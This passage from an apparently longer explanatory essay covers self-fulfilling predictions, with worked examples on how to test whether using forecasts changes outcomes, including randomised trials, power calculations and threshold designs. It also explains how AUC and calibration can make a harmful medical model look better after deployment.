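King and Mertens argue that process mistakes also make it hard to hold anyone accountable. They draw on the philosopher Angela Smith's idea that a person is answerable for an outcome if it makes sense to ask her for reasons that might justify bringing it about. If a credit-scoring agency were asked why it helped to push a borrower into default, it would reply that it only predicted the default. The lender that charged a higher rate would reply that it only responded to the risk. Both replies are sincere, and both assume that the default was going to happen regardless of what the agency and the lender did.

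There may be only two parties here, the forecaster and the user, and neither thinks it contributed to the outcome. This differs from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. Often nobody asks whether the forecaster or the user contributed, because an outcome that matches the forecast doesn't seem to need explaining. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that medical models can perform well after deployment and still harm patients.

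If the borrower would have defaulted anyway, the agency and the lender are arguably less to blame. King and Mertens accept this but point out that neither is any more aware of its part in the default. A lender that knows its rates cause defaults and still blames the score does not have this excuse, and King and Mertens say it could be accused of "agency laundering".

It can be hard to establish what a prediction contributed to a decision. In a Wisconsin case, prosecutors charged Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. A report to the court included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores should not determine whether he got probation or how severe his sentence was, but the court cited them when it ruled out probation. After receiving the maximum penalty on two counts, Loomis asked for a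 new hearing. The court refused, saying that it had used the scores only to corroborate its findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should have asked whether the sentence would have been the same if the scores had been different. A judge might give a defendant six years with no score, six with a high score and four with a low one. If his score is high, she can truthfully say that she would have given him six years without it, even though a low score would have reduced his sentence to four. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen are right that the court's answer doesn't rule out an influence, but it does answer the narrower complaint that looking at the scores made the actual defendant's sentence longer. The state's Supreme Court later allowed judges to consider such scores as one factor among many, which makes the influence of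 any single score even harder to trace.

### Misunderstanding the task or asking for the wrong prediction

King and Mertens trace the mistake to how people understand what they are doing. Zezulka and Genin think the real fault is that people base decisions on the wrong kind of prediction, and that this kind of diagnosis misses it.

When a standard statistical model predicts that a patient is at low risk, the prediction means that she is at low risk if doctors give her the treatment that similar patients have received. Zezulka and Genin call this the contemplative reading. It suits gamblers and insurers, who don't choose the treatment. A doctor deciding whether to admit the patient is likely to take the prediction to mean that she is at low risk whatever the doctor does, a misunderstanding that could be fatal for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

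The forecast "This worker is at high risk of long-term unemployment" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the worker will probably stay unemployed whatever the caseworker does (the fatalistic reading), or that he will probably stay unemployed unless she intervenes (the hortative reading). A caseworker who reads it the first way may give his training place to somebody else, while one who reads it the second way may move him to the front of the queue.

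This account better explains how well-informed people make the mistake. Doctors know that intensive care saves lives, so they are unlikely to think their treatment has no effect. But they don't know which treatment the forecast assumes, and reminding them that treatment matters would not tell them.

King and Mertens give the better explanation when users do not realise they are influencing the outcome. A lender that charges risky borrowers more to cover its expected losses may never consider that a higher interest rate can itself cause default. Until it does, it won't ask for a forecast of defaults at each rate.

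Zezulka and Genin also limit their argument to predictions about individuals that help someone allocate a benefit such as training or a hospital bed. They set aside effects on whole populations, such as people staying at home after seeing an epidemic forecast. They assume that telling a decision maker what would happen under each option doesn't change how well the options work. They consider this realistic if the decision maker doesn't deliver the treatment herself and the forecast is private or sensitively communicated. At Oak School, the teachers both received the forecasts and taught the children, so a forecast of how a child would do with harder work could have changed how well they taught the child that work.

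The two accounts are more compatible than Zezulka and Genin suggest. People who misunderstand the task can ask for the wrong prediction, and correcting the misunderstanding does not by itself give them the right one. Both papers rely mainly on examples, so how often each problem occurs in practice is an open question.

### What developers, deployers and regulators should do

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) criticize researchers on algorithmic fairness for concentrating on bias and discrimination and paying little attention to predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. They argue that such predictions create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers, and they call on researchers to investigate these effects and find ways to manage them. Giving responsibilities to both developers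 and deployers is sensible, because otherwise each can blame the other.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen are more specific in their earlier paper on criminal justice. They want developers and users to ensure that a risk tool predicts only behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction, and to be accountable for any harm if they fail. This requires explaining how the tool interacts with courts, prisons and other institutions, which they call "explainability-in-context". An ordinary explanation of a model describes how it reached its output. In the example of the biased judges, it would correctly include the weight the model gave to gender. An explanation in context would add that gender predicts reoffending only because judges sent more men to prison.

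This standard is hard to meet because the developer would have to separate the effects of prison from everything else that leads people to reoffend, and know what judges do with the scores. A company that keeps its analysts away from its users could not meet it. Selbst and colleagues suggest pilot studies, which could show before full deployment whether judges follow a tool's recommendations.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen don't want courts to give up risk tools altogether. A judge who privately decides that a defendant is dangerous can start the same chain of events, and her reasoning is harder to inspect than a tool's. King and Mertens see no quick fix. They compare the problem to implicit bias, since people may not be fully accountable for biases they are unaware of, but they can learn to recognise them. Greater awareness would help, but the duties that Khosrowi and van Basshuysen propose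 would help a defendant like Loomis more, because he could demand an explanation from both the court and the tool's developer.

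## Finding out whether use changes the outcome

A developer needs to know whether a risk score affects defendants at all before explaining how. The best first step is to trace on paper how the score could affect the outcome. This takes little effort and gives a rough estimate of the effect's size, which determines how large an experiment would have to be to detect it.

### Tracing a forecast to its outcome

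The tracing procedure has four steps:

1. List everyone who receives the forecast, including any software that acts on it.
2. Write down what each of them will do differently because of it.
3. Follow each action to see whether it reaches the outcome, the measurement of the outcome, or both.
4. Estimate the direction and rough size of each effect, and add them up.

Knowing what gives a prediction its influence helps with the first two steps. In *Performative Power in Science*, Van Basshuysen argues that a prediction's influence depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them. If a passer-by predicts that a bank will fail tomorrow, few people hear it and fewer believe it. The same prediction from a well-known economic think tank could start a run on the bank.

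Suppose a hospital's emergency department publishes a forecast of the average wait each evening. The forecast is usually 3 hours, but tonight it is 4. The figures in this example are invented.

| Who sees the forecast | What they do differently | Change in actual wait | Change in recorded wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at home | 20 of the usual 100 patients check the website, and 5 of them stay away | -7.5 min | -7.5 min |
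| Charge nurse | Calls in another doctor on half of such evenings | -10 min | -10 min |
| Off-duty nurses | Some turn down an extra shift | +2.5 min | +2.5 min |
| Reception clerk | Stops the clock when a nurse greets the patient, not when a doctor examines them | 0 | -5 min |
| Total | | -15 min | -20 min |

Raising the forecast by 60 minutes therefore shortens the actual wait by about 15 minutes and the recorded wait by about 20. The first three rows are examples of substantive sensitivity, and the clerk's row is an example of interpretive sensitivity. Most of the effects shorten the wait when the forecast rises, so the forecast will tend to be too high.

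Few people could fill in such a table with confidence, but even guesses are useful. Here they show that the result depends mostly on the charge nurse, so the auditor should talk to her first. The table will omit any path nobody has thought of, so the auditor should also measure the effect if possible.

### Why comparing high and low predictions fails

Comparing cases that received high predictions with cases that received low ones doesn't measure the effect of using the predictions, because the predictions and the outcomes depend on the same features.

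Suppose half of a lender's borrowers have unstable jobs. Of these, 30 percent default, compared with 5 percent of the rest. A model uses job records to label the first group high risk and the second low risk, but nobody at the lender looks at the labels. The two groups' default rates still differ by 25 percentage points. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out that the aim of fitting such a model is to make the two groups as different as possible.

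The comparison can even get the direction of the effect wrong. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied a system that labels pupils by their risk of not graduating from high school on time, so that schools can help those at high risk. A better comparison, described below, suggests that the high-risk label raised a pupil's chance of graduating, if it had any effect. But fewer than 70 percent of high-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk pupils, so someone who compared only these figures might conclude that the label did a lot of harm.

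### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose to break the link between features and predictions by assigning the predictions at random. Their method is for predictions and outcomes that take only two values, such as "will default" and "will not default", and it works as follows:

1. Choose a set of cases and a significance threshold, usually 0.05. If predictions have no effect, the test will then wrongly report one about 5 percent of the time.
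2. For each case, toss a fair coin to decide which of the two predictions to give.
3. Wait for the outcome and record it.
4. Count how often each outcome followed each prediction, which gives a table of four numbers.
5. Run a standard test, such as the chi-squared test, of whether the outcome rates in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, conclude that the predictions affect the outcome.

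In the lending example, the coin would split borrowers with unstable jobs about evenly between the two groups. If the predictions had no effect, about 17.5 percent of each group would default.

Gower-Winter and Krempl recommend doing this while collecting data, before anyone trains a model. That could prevent a lot of harm, but it takes more than labelling data. Predictions can change the outcome only if somebody acts on them, so the test needs real users who find them credible. A loan officer who knows the predictions are random will ignore them, and the test will show no effect even if she would have acted on real ones.

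### How many cases the test needs

Let α₀ be the outcome rate among cases that receive one prediction and α₁ the rate among cases that receive the other. For a threshold of 0.05, Gower-Winter and Krempl give the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) - (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ - α₁)²]

In the formula, 3.841 is the chi-squared statistic that gives a p-value of 0.05. The formula gives about 336 cases per group for outcome rates of 10 and 15 percent, and about 7,200 for rates of 10 and 11 percent. It divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so a difference one fifth as large needs roughly 25 times as many cases. The increase here is a little smaller because 11 percent is further from one half than 15 percent, which makes the outcomes less variable.

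To see where the formula comes from, take 336 cases per group and rates of 10 and 15 percent. On average, 33.6 cases in one group and 50.4 in the other will have the outcome. If the predictions had no effect, both groups would average 42. The chi-squared statistic squares the gap between each count and its no-effect value, divides by the no-effect value, and adds up the results. Each group is 8.4 away from 42, and also 8.4 away from the 294 cases expected not to have the outcome:

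2 × (8.4² / 42) + 2 × (8.4² / 294) = 3.36 + 0.48 = 3.84

With 336 cases per group, the statistic only just reaches the threshold when the counts equal their averages. In a real experiment the counts vary by chance, so the test misses a real effect about half the time. That is too often to support Gower-Winter and Krempl's description of N as the minimum needed to detect an effect reliably.

Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The statistic calculated from the average counts must then be about 7.85, which is (1.96 + 0.84)². Here 1.96 is the square root of the threshold, 3.841, and 0.84 is the margin a normally distributed result needs to clear the threshold four times out of five. Since 7.85 is about twice 3.841, the experiment needs about twice as many cases as one whose average counts only just reach the threshold.

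| Outcome rates | Formula (about 50% power) | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 690 | 920 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,200 | 14,800 | 19,700 |

These numbers are per group, so a lender that wanted 80 percent power to find a one-point effect would need to give random predictions to nearly 30,000 borrowers in total.

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available cases. They suggest that machine learning may be inappropriate where a large enough test would be too costly or unethical and no other method works. That seems too strong as a general rule, because an effect too small to detect may also be too small to matter, depending on what people use the forecast for.

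### A test on a shopping site

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no data set collected to study this question, so they adapted one from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. For some visitors, the site had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. The researchers treated left and right as the two predictions and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks on men's items (p = 0.014), but they found no sign of an effect on women's items (p = 0.87).

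They then drew many smaller samples to see how often the test would find the effect on men's items. It did so in 9 percent of samples at N = 10,000 and 52 percent at N = 100,000. The effect was tiny, with a correlation of about 0.004 between position and clicks. The formula gives roughly 120,000 cases per group for a correlation that weak, so we would expect the test to detect it about half the time at 100,000.

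This shows how the test behaves on real clicks, but a position on a page isn't a forecast, and no user relied on a forecast. The women's data are also weak evidence that the test seldom raises false alarms, because Gower-Winter and Krempl used the same data to infer that there was no effect.

More seriously, the method assumes that predictions have the same kind of effect on everyone. Suppose a high-risk label raises the default rate of younger borrowers from 10 to 15 percent, because the lender charges them more, but lowers the rate of older borrowers from 15 to 10 percent, because it makes them careful. If the two groups are the same size, 12.5 percent of borrowers default whichever label they get, and the test can't find a difference however large the sample. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that in such cases a positive result is still sound, but a negative one doesn't rule out an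 effect. It is sensible to decide in advance which groups might react differently and test each separately, though this again takes more cases.

### What randomised experiments have found

One of the largest measured effects of a prediction on its outcome comes from online search. A search engine's ranking is in effect a prediction of which results people will want, and people tend to click on whatever is near the top. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much the order affects clicks, without help from the search companies. A browser extension rearranged the results page before the user saw it, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

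In its usual place, the first result received 43 percent of clicks. Its share fell to 24 percent when the extension swapped it with the second result, and by 27 points when the extension swapped it with the third. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so each ranking would have seemed right. Google's ranking still contained information, because its first choice received more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension put them there.

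The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, so they may not be typical. However, in a case about whether Google favoured its own shopping service, the European Commission had reported a similar loss of traffic in Britain when a result dropped two places. The experiment also assumes that the order of results in one search doesn't affect what the user does in the next. To make this plausible, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small enough that test users didn't seem to notice them. The Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. If Google ranked results badly for a year, people might learn to scroll past the first one, and the effect of position could shrink.

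The effects of teachers' expectations seem much smaller. In the Oak School experiment, the randomly chosen "bloomers" gained about 12 IQ points, and the other children about 8. Nearly all the difference came from the first two grades. The psychologist Robert Thorndike soon objected that the test was unsuitable for the youngest children, and pointed to a class whose average reasoning score at the start was an implausible 31.

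In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 later experiments and found that a false forecast raised pupils' IQ scores when teachers received it within about two weeks of meeting the class. It had almost no effect when teachers already knew the pupils, presumably because they trusted their own impressions more. A 2005 review by Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that such effects are real but usually small, and that teachers' expectations match pupils' results mainly because the expectations are accurate. In terms of the tracing procedure, Oak School's teachers all received the forecast, but how much they acted on it probably depended on what else they knew.

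Elections are harder to study, because nobody can rerun one without its forecasts. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, used experiments to study forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning. Such forecasts can make a close race look settled. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52 percent of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 84 percent, which many people might read as a large lead.

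The project page for *Projecting confidence* describes a national survey experiment in which some people saw the chance of winning and others saw the equivalent vote share and margin of error. The first group was much more certain about who would win. The researchers studied turnout with an economic game that stood in for an election. Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* reports that people voted less in the game when the forecast gave one side a very high or very low chance.

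This is good evidence that forecasts can discourage voting, but it doesn't measure how much they do so in a real election, where people also vote out of duty, habit or loyalty. *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* acknowledges that the researchers can't say whether forecasts decided the 2016 American presidential election.

A reliable estimate of how forecasts affect turnout wouldn't show whether they change who wins. If a forecast keeps the same share of each candidate's supporters at home, the winner will almost always be the same. The favourite becomes less likely to win if a larger share of their own supporters stay at home, and more likely to win if a larger share of the underdog's do. Westwood and colleagues found that media with liberal audiences featured these forecasts especially prominently. In 2016, when the forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton, this would have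 made them more likely to reduce her chances of winning.

### When random predictions would be unethical

Showing search results in the wrong order does little harm, but a hospital could not give coma patients random prognoses. Auditors have several less harmful ways to test whether using a prediction changes the outcome.

One way to test whether using a prediction changes the outcome is to give only genuine predictions and randomise who sees them. In 2014, the US Department of Education began a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, and assigned about half of the schools to adopt an early warning system for pupils at risk of dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, slightly fewer students were often absent in the schools assigned to the system, but there was no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. A similar trial in 41 schools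 led to much the same conclusion after two years.

A trial like this is more informative if the researchers also calculate the predictions in schools that don't see them, because they can then compare pupils with the same predicted risk. For example, if 30 percent of such pupils drop out where counsellors don't see the score and 24 percent drop out where they do, using the score lowered the dropout rate in that group by 6 percentage points. This effect could be hard to see in an average over all pupils, because most of them were never likely to drop out.

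For numerical forecasts, an auditor can instead add a small random amount to each forecast. The hospital could raise its published forecast by 10 minutes on randomly chosen evenings and lower it by 10 on the others. If waits then average 5 minutes less on the evenings with the higher forecast, each extra minute of forecast shortens the wait by a quarter of a minute. Changes this small would hardly inconvenience anyone, but their effects would also be small, so detecting them would take many evenings. If waits usually differ from the forecast by about 40 minutes, the hospital would need about 1,000 evenings with each change for 80 percent power to detect a 5-minute difference. One hospital would take more than five years to collect that much data, so several would have to take part.

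### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

If an organisation already uses a cut-off, an auditor may not need to randomise. Pupils who score just above and just below the cut-off will be similar in most respects, but only one group gets the high-risk label. Statisticians call a comparison of these groups a regression discontinuity design.

Perdomo and colleagues used this design in Wisconsin, where the state's Department of Public Instruction calculates each pupil's chance of graduating on time. The department adds and subtracts a margin of error, about 0.03 for most pupils, to get an upper and a lower figure. It labels a pupil high risk if the upper figure is below 0.785, low risk if the lower figure is above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. With a margin of 0.03, a pupil whose calculated chance is 0.754 gets the high-risk label and one at 0.756 gets the moderate-risk label, although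 they don't differ in any important way.

The researchers took pupils within 0.01 of each border, fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the border. They included only districts that had logged on to the system at least once a year.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
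| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | -2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | -2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

A warning system is supposed to prevent the outcomes it predicts. Both estimates are in that direction, but both intervals include zero. *Social Prediction* describes the system as having shown no effect, which is too strong. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with an effect of 10 points, which would be a great success for a school programme. If the true effect of the high-risk label is 4.8 points, a study would need about four times as many pupils near the border to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

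It is also hard to know what schools did because of the label. The department recommended that they attend to high-risk pupils first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. So if the label really had no effect, nobody can tell whether counsellors ignored it or gave pupils help that didn't work. Carrying out the second step of the tracing procedure in 2012 would have revealed that the records were missing.

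A threshold design is convincing only if, without the label, the outcome would change smoothly across the threshold. This condition fails if anything else changes at the same score, such as eligibility for a grant, or if people can adjust scores to move a pupil across the threshold. People also have to act on the label rather than the score. Wisconsin's system produces both, and a counsellor who works down a list of scores will treat pupils at 0.754 and 0.756 alike. The design would then show no effect, even if her use of the scores was changing many pupils' outcomes.

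Even a sound result applies only to pupils near the border. A pupil with a score of 0.3 may gain much more from extra help than one with 0.75, or much less, and the comparison doesn't show which.

### When existing records are enough

Often an auditor has only the records of past predictions and outcomes. The auditor can use these to learn how the predictions affected outcomes if similar cases received different predictions. The auditor must also know every feature that influenced both the outcome and either the prediction or how people used it.

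The two conditions are hard to meet together. If a model always gives the same prediction for the same features, an auditor who compares people with identical features can't compare outcomes under different predictions. If similar people did receive different predictions, she needs to know why. A loan officer may have overridden the model because a borrower seemed worried about money, and that worry could itself predict default.

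Records are most useful when similar cases received different predictions for reasons unrelated to the cases themselves. For example, a lender might replace its model in half of its branches in March and in the rest in June, with the order depending only on when engineers were available. Between March and June, similar borrowers in different branches would receive different scores, and the lender could compare their default rates. Comparing borrowers before and after a change made everywhere at once gives much weaker evidence, because the economy might also have changed.

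Gower-Winter and Krempl tested a method that makes this kind of before-and-after comparison by checking whether the share of actual positives a model catches changes once people start using the model. In simulations where predictions affected outcomes only when they were wrong, the method was less consistent than random predictions, partly because an accurate model made too few mistakes to reveal the effect. Random predictions do better because about half of them are wrong, which also makes them hard to justify for patients. The comparison with random predictions is slightly uncertain because Gower-Winter and Krempl couldn't get the original code and rebuilt the method from its description.

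### When the effect is small enough to ignore

Almost any forecast that people use affects something, so an auditor needs to know when the effect is safe to ignore. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a response function, which gives the average outcome each possible forecast would produce. Its slope is how much the average outcome changes when the forecast rises by one unit. In the hospital example, raising the forecast wait by 60 minutes shortens the actual wait by 15 minutes, so the slope is -0.25.

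The effect of using a forecast is roughly the slope times the likely change in the forecast, meaning how far it might move from what people would otherwise have assumed. The auditor should compare this, ignoring its sign, with the ordinary forecast error, which is how far outcomes typically fall from the forecast when nobody reacts to it:

ratio = (slope × likely change in forecast) / ordinary forecast error

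If the effect shifts every outcome by the same amount, its square adds to the squared ordinary error. A ratio of 0.25 therefore raises the typical error by 3 percent, a ratio of 0.5 by 12 percent, and a ratio of 1 by 41 percent. For most purposes 0.25 is a reasonable cut-off, although the exact number is arbitrary.

Suppose the hospital's ordinary error is 40 minutes. On most evenings its forecast is within 30 minutes of what people expect, so the effect is at most 7.5 minutes and the ratio at most about 0.19, which is small enough to ignore. On a public holiday the forecast might be 3 hours above the usual figure. The effect would then be 45 minutes, which is larger than the ordinary error, so the hospital would need to account for it. The central bank discussed earlier would too, because with a slope of -0.5, a forecast 2 points above target moved inflation by as much as the noise did.

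The rule needs some care because the slope may not be constant. If ambulances go elsewhere whenever the forecast reaches 4 hours, raising it from 3 hours 55 minutes to 4 hours could have a large effect, even if smaller changes at other levels have almost none.

The auditor should also use the largest slope consistent with the evidence, not just the best estimate. Perdomo and colleagues couldn't rule out either zero or 11 points for the label's effect, so their study doesn't justify ignoring it.

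Finally, the effect should be compared with the ordinary error in the quantity that matters for the decision. Averaging over many cases reduces ordinary error but not a constant effect. If the hospital's forecasts every evening for a year are 30 minutes above what people would otherwise expect, they will shorten the year's average wait by 7.5 minutes. The ordinary error in that average is about 2 minutes if errors on different evenings are independent. An effect that is negligible to someone deciding whether to go in tonight is then more than three times the ordinary error for a manager planning next year's budget.

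Weather forecasts usually pass this test easily because the slope is zero. They may not pass if the outcome is something people can change, such as deaths in a heatwave or electricity demand on a cold evening. A forecast can also change the measurement. If a tornado warning sends observers out to look, they may report a small tornado that nobody would otherwise have seen.

Unpublished predictions usually pass too, because the people who could change the outcome don't know about them. But an investment fund that trades on a secret forecast can still move the price it predicted. Van Basshuysen adds that other people may be able to work out the same prediction and publish it. A forecast that nobody knows about or uses has no effect on its outcome, but the forecaster should check from time to time that this is still the case.

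## Judging an accuracy record after predictions have been used

After a forecast has been used, people usually judge it by comparing it with what happened. If using the forecast affected the outcome, a worthless forecast can match the outcome and a good one can miss it.

### Three captains and a broken system

King and Mertens imagine a city whose data scientists send the police daily predictions of crime hotspots. A software update introduces a bug that makes the predictions essentially random, and nobody notices. Three captains then rely on them for a month. Captain Deployment sends extra patrols to the hotspots. Captain Rotation considers hotspots hard work, so she rotates officers through them to share the burden, but patrols every area as heavily as before. Captain Avoidance wants to spare her officers stress, so she sends them elsewhere.

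King and Mertens give no figures, so the ones below are invented. Suppose each captain has 100 similar areas, the system marks the same 20 as hotspots all month, and her officers record 1,000 offences in total.

| Captain | Offences per predicted hotspot | Offences per other area | How the forecasts look to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 14 | 9 | Accurate |
| Rotation | 10 | 10 | Worthless |
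| Avoidance | 6 | 11 | Worse than worthless |

Captain Rotation can see clearly that the predictions are wrong, and she can complain to the data scientists. Her use of the predictions doesn't affect recorded crime, so her figures are a fair test of them. Captain Deployment sees little or no sign of the error. A few of her hotspots will stay quiet, because extra officers don't guarantee there will be crime to record, but the general pattern is what she expected. She has no reason to look for a bug or question her patrols, and will probably trust the system more next month.

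Captain Avoidance also gets an error signal. King and Mertens are right that it may help her notice her process mistake, but she could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the system had been working, and its hotspots would have had 16 recorded offences each under ordinary patrols, compared with 8.5 in each of the other areas. If moving her officers had the same proportional effect as before, she would have recorded about 10 in each hotspot and 9 in each of the other areas. She would have blamed the system for the small difference, which she had caused by moving her officers.

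Captain Deployment could have worked out that patrols affect crime figures. King and Mertens are more worried about systems that are too complicated for anyone to work out such effects. In those systems, checking forecasts against outcomes may be the only quality control available, and people can check every forecast carefully and still miss these effects.

As another check, the data scientists could compare the three precincts. All three captains received equally bad forecasts, so if the precincts are otherwise similar, the differences between the captains' records must come from how they used the forecasts. No captain could see this from her own figures.

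### A model that looks better as more patients die

The same thing can happen in a hospital, with worse consequences. Suppose, again with invented figures, that doctors treat 200 patients with the same disease, half at high risk and half at low risk. With treatment, 30 percent of the high-risk group and 10 percent of the low-risk group die. A model ranks the two groups correctly. The treatment is unpleasant and scarce, so the doctors stop giving it to patients who are likely to die anyway. Among the next 200 patients, 50 percent of the untreated high-risk group die.

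Medical researchers often judge such a model by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of deaths that the model correctly flags against the share of survivors that it wrongly flags, for every threshold that doctors might use. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

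Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in their proofs that when a model distinguishes only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity (the share of deaths that fall in the high-risk group) and specificity (the share of survivors who are in the low-risk group).

| | Everyone treated | High-risk group untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the high-risk group | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Deaths in the low-risk group | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
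| Overall death rate | 20% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 30/40 = 75% | 50/60 = 83% |
| Specificity | 90/160 = 56% | 90/140 = 64% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Withholding treatment caused 20 extra deaths in every 200 patients. These deaths raised the AUC by making the two groups more different, which made it easier to tell patients who die from patients who survive. The model did not change, and the doctors learned nothing new about the disease.

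The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose another hospital has never used the treatment, and 50 percent of its high-risk patients and 10 percent of its low-risk patients die. It introduces the model and starts treating the high-risk group, whose death rate falls to 30 percent. The overall death rate falls from 30 to 20 percent, and the AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.66. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would withdraw this model and keep the one in the previous example, which is causing deaths.

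### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out in general when this happens. Their setting is deliberately simple: two groups of patients, one treatment that patients either get or don't, and one outcome that either happens or doesn't. They make three main assumptions:

1. Before the model, doctors treated everyone or nobody.
2. With the model, doctors treat one group and not the other.
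3. The mix of patients stays the same.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. King and Mertens's definition instead concerns how an outcome came about. A model whose use affected nobody would meet only the first definition.

Suppose doctors use a model to reserve a treatment for patients with a good predicted prognosis, and the treatment improves survival in both prognosis groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, then cannot fall, however accurate the model was beforehand. If doctors previously treated everyone, the patients who lose the treatment are worse off. So a harmful model can rank patients as well as before or better, and a good result in an earlier validation study doesn't rule out the harm.

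Under the three assumptions, an auditor who knows whose treatment changed can use the change in AUC to tell whether a model did harm.

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | Whose treatment changed | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Good prognosis only | Patients with a bad prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Good prognosis only | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
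| Everyone | Bad prognosis only | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Bad prognosis only | Patients with a bad prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

In every row, only one group's treatment changes, and the AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart. That happens when the change makes patients with a bad prognosis do worse or patients with a good prognosis do better.

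Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical case involving radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a model that predicts six-month survival gives them a lower chance than patients with slow-growing tumours. A medical centre that wants to reduce overtreatment therefore stops offering radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre treats the patients who don't benefit and turns away those who would, yet the model's AUC goes up.

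The centre is fictional, but doctors do treat patients less aggressively when their prognosis is bad. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients treatment that seems futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't show that these scores have done harm. In their simulations, though, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even when treatment effects weren't extreme, sometimes gaining more than 0.1. These results make the problem plausible in real hospitals, but they don't show how common it is.

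The table is hard to apply in practice because doctors seldom treat everyone or nobody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated treatment policies, and models with more than two groups, to future work. They recommend the table only to check whether a model did harm when a hospital has already deployed it without a proper evaluation.

### What calibration can and can't reveal

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while calibration also depends on the risks themselves. If a model is calibrated, then 30 percent of the patients given a 30 percent risk of death, for example, go on to die.

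In the first hospital, a calibrated model would have predicted death rates of 30 and 10 percent. After the doctors withheld treatment, 50 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent died. An auditor who checked calibration would have noticed the change. She would also have found a mismatch in the second hospital, where the model predicted that 50 percent of the high-risk group would die and only 30 percent did. The auditor therefore needs to check whether more or fewer patients died than predicted, because poor calibration alone is not a sign of harm.

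Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. If a model helped doctors save high-risk patients, fewer of those patients would die than it had predicted, so it would no longer be calibrated.

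The proof is sound in its setting, but "useless" is too strong. If radiotherapy does not prolong survival in patients with slow-growing tumours, a model that leads doctors to stop giving it to them leaves survival unchanged and stays calibrated. It also spares those patients the side effects, which is a good reason to use the model.

The result also depends on the model distinguishing only two groups. Most real models give the same risk to patients who differ in other ways. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent risk to equal numbers of men and women, and doctors stop treating all of them. If the women needed the treatment and the men were better off without it, the death rate might rise to 40 percent among the women and fall to 20 percent among the men. The average would still be 30 percent, so the model would look calibrated even though using it had changed many patients' outcomes. Checking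 calibration within subgroups would reveal this if the auditor picked the right ones.

### Patients who can't prove the prognosis wrong

After a cardiac arrest, doctors can often restart a patient's heart, but the patient may remain in a coma. If tests suggest a poor outcome and doctors withdraw life support, the patient's death doesn't show whether the prognosis was right. Mertens points out that researchers can normally improve a test by looking back at the cases it got wrong. Here they can't identify the patients who received a poor prognosis but would have recovered.

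Suppose that 100 of 200 coma patients would recover if doctors continued life support, and 100 would not. A test gives a poor prognosis to 80 of those who would not recover and, wrongly, to 10 of those who would. Its false positive rate, the share of recoverable patients to whom it gives a poor prognosis, is 10 percent. Doctors withdraw life support from all 90 patients with a poor prognosis, and all 90 die. The hospital's records now contain 90 patients who recovered, none of whom had a poor prognosis, so the test's false positive rate appears to be zero.

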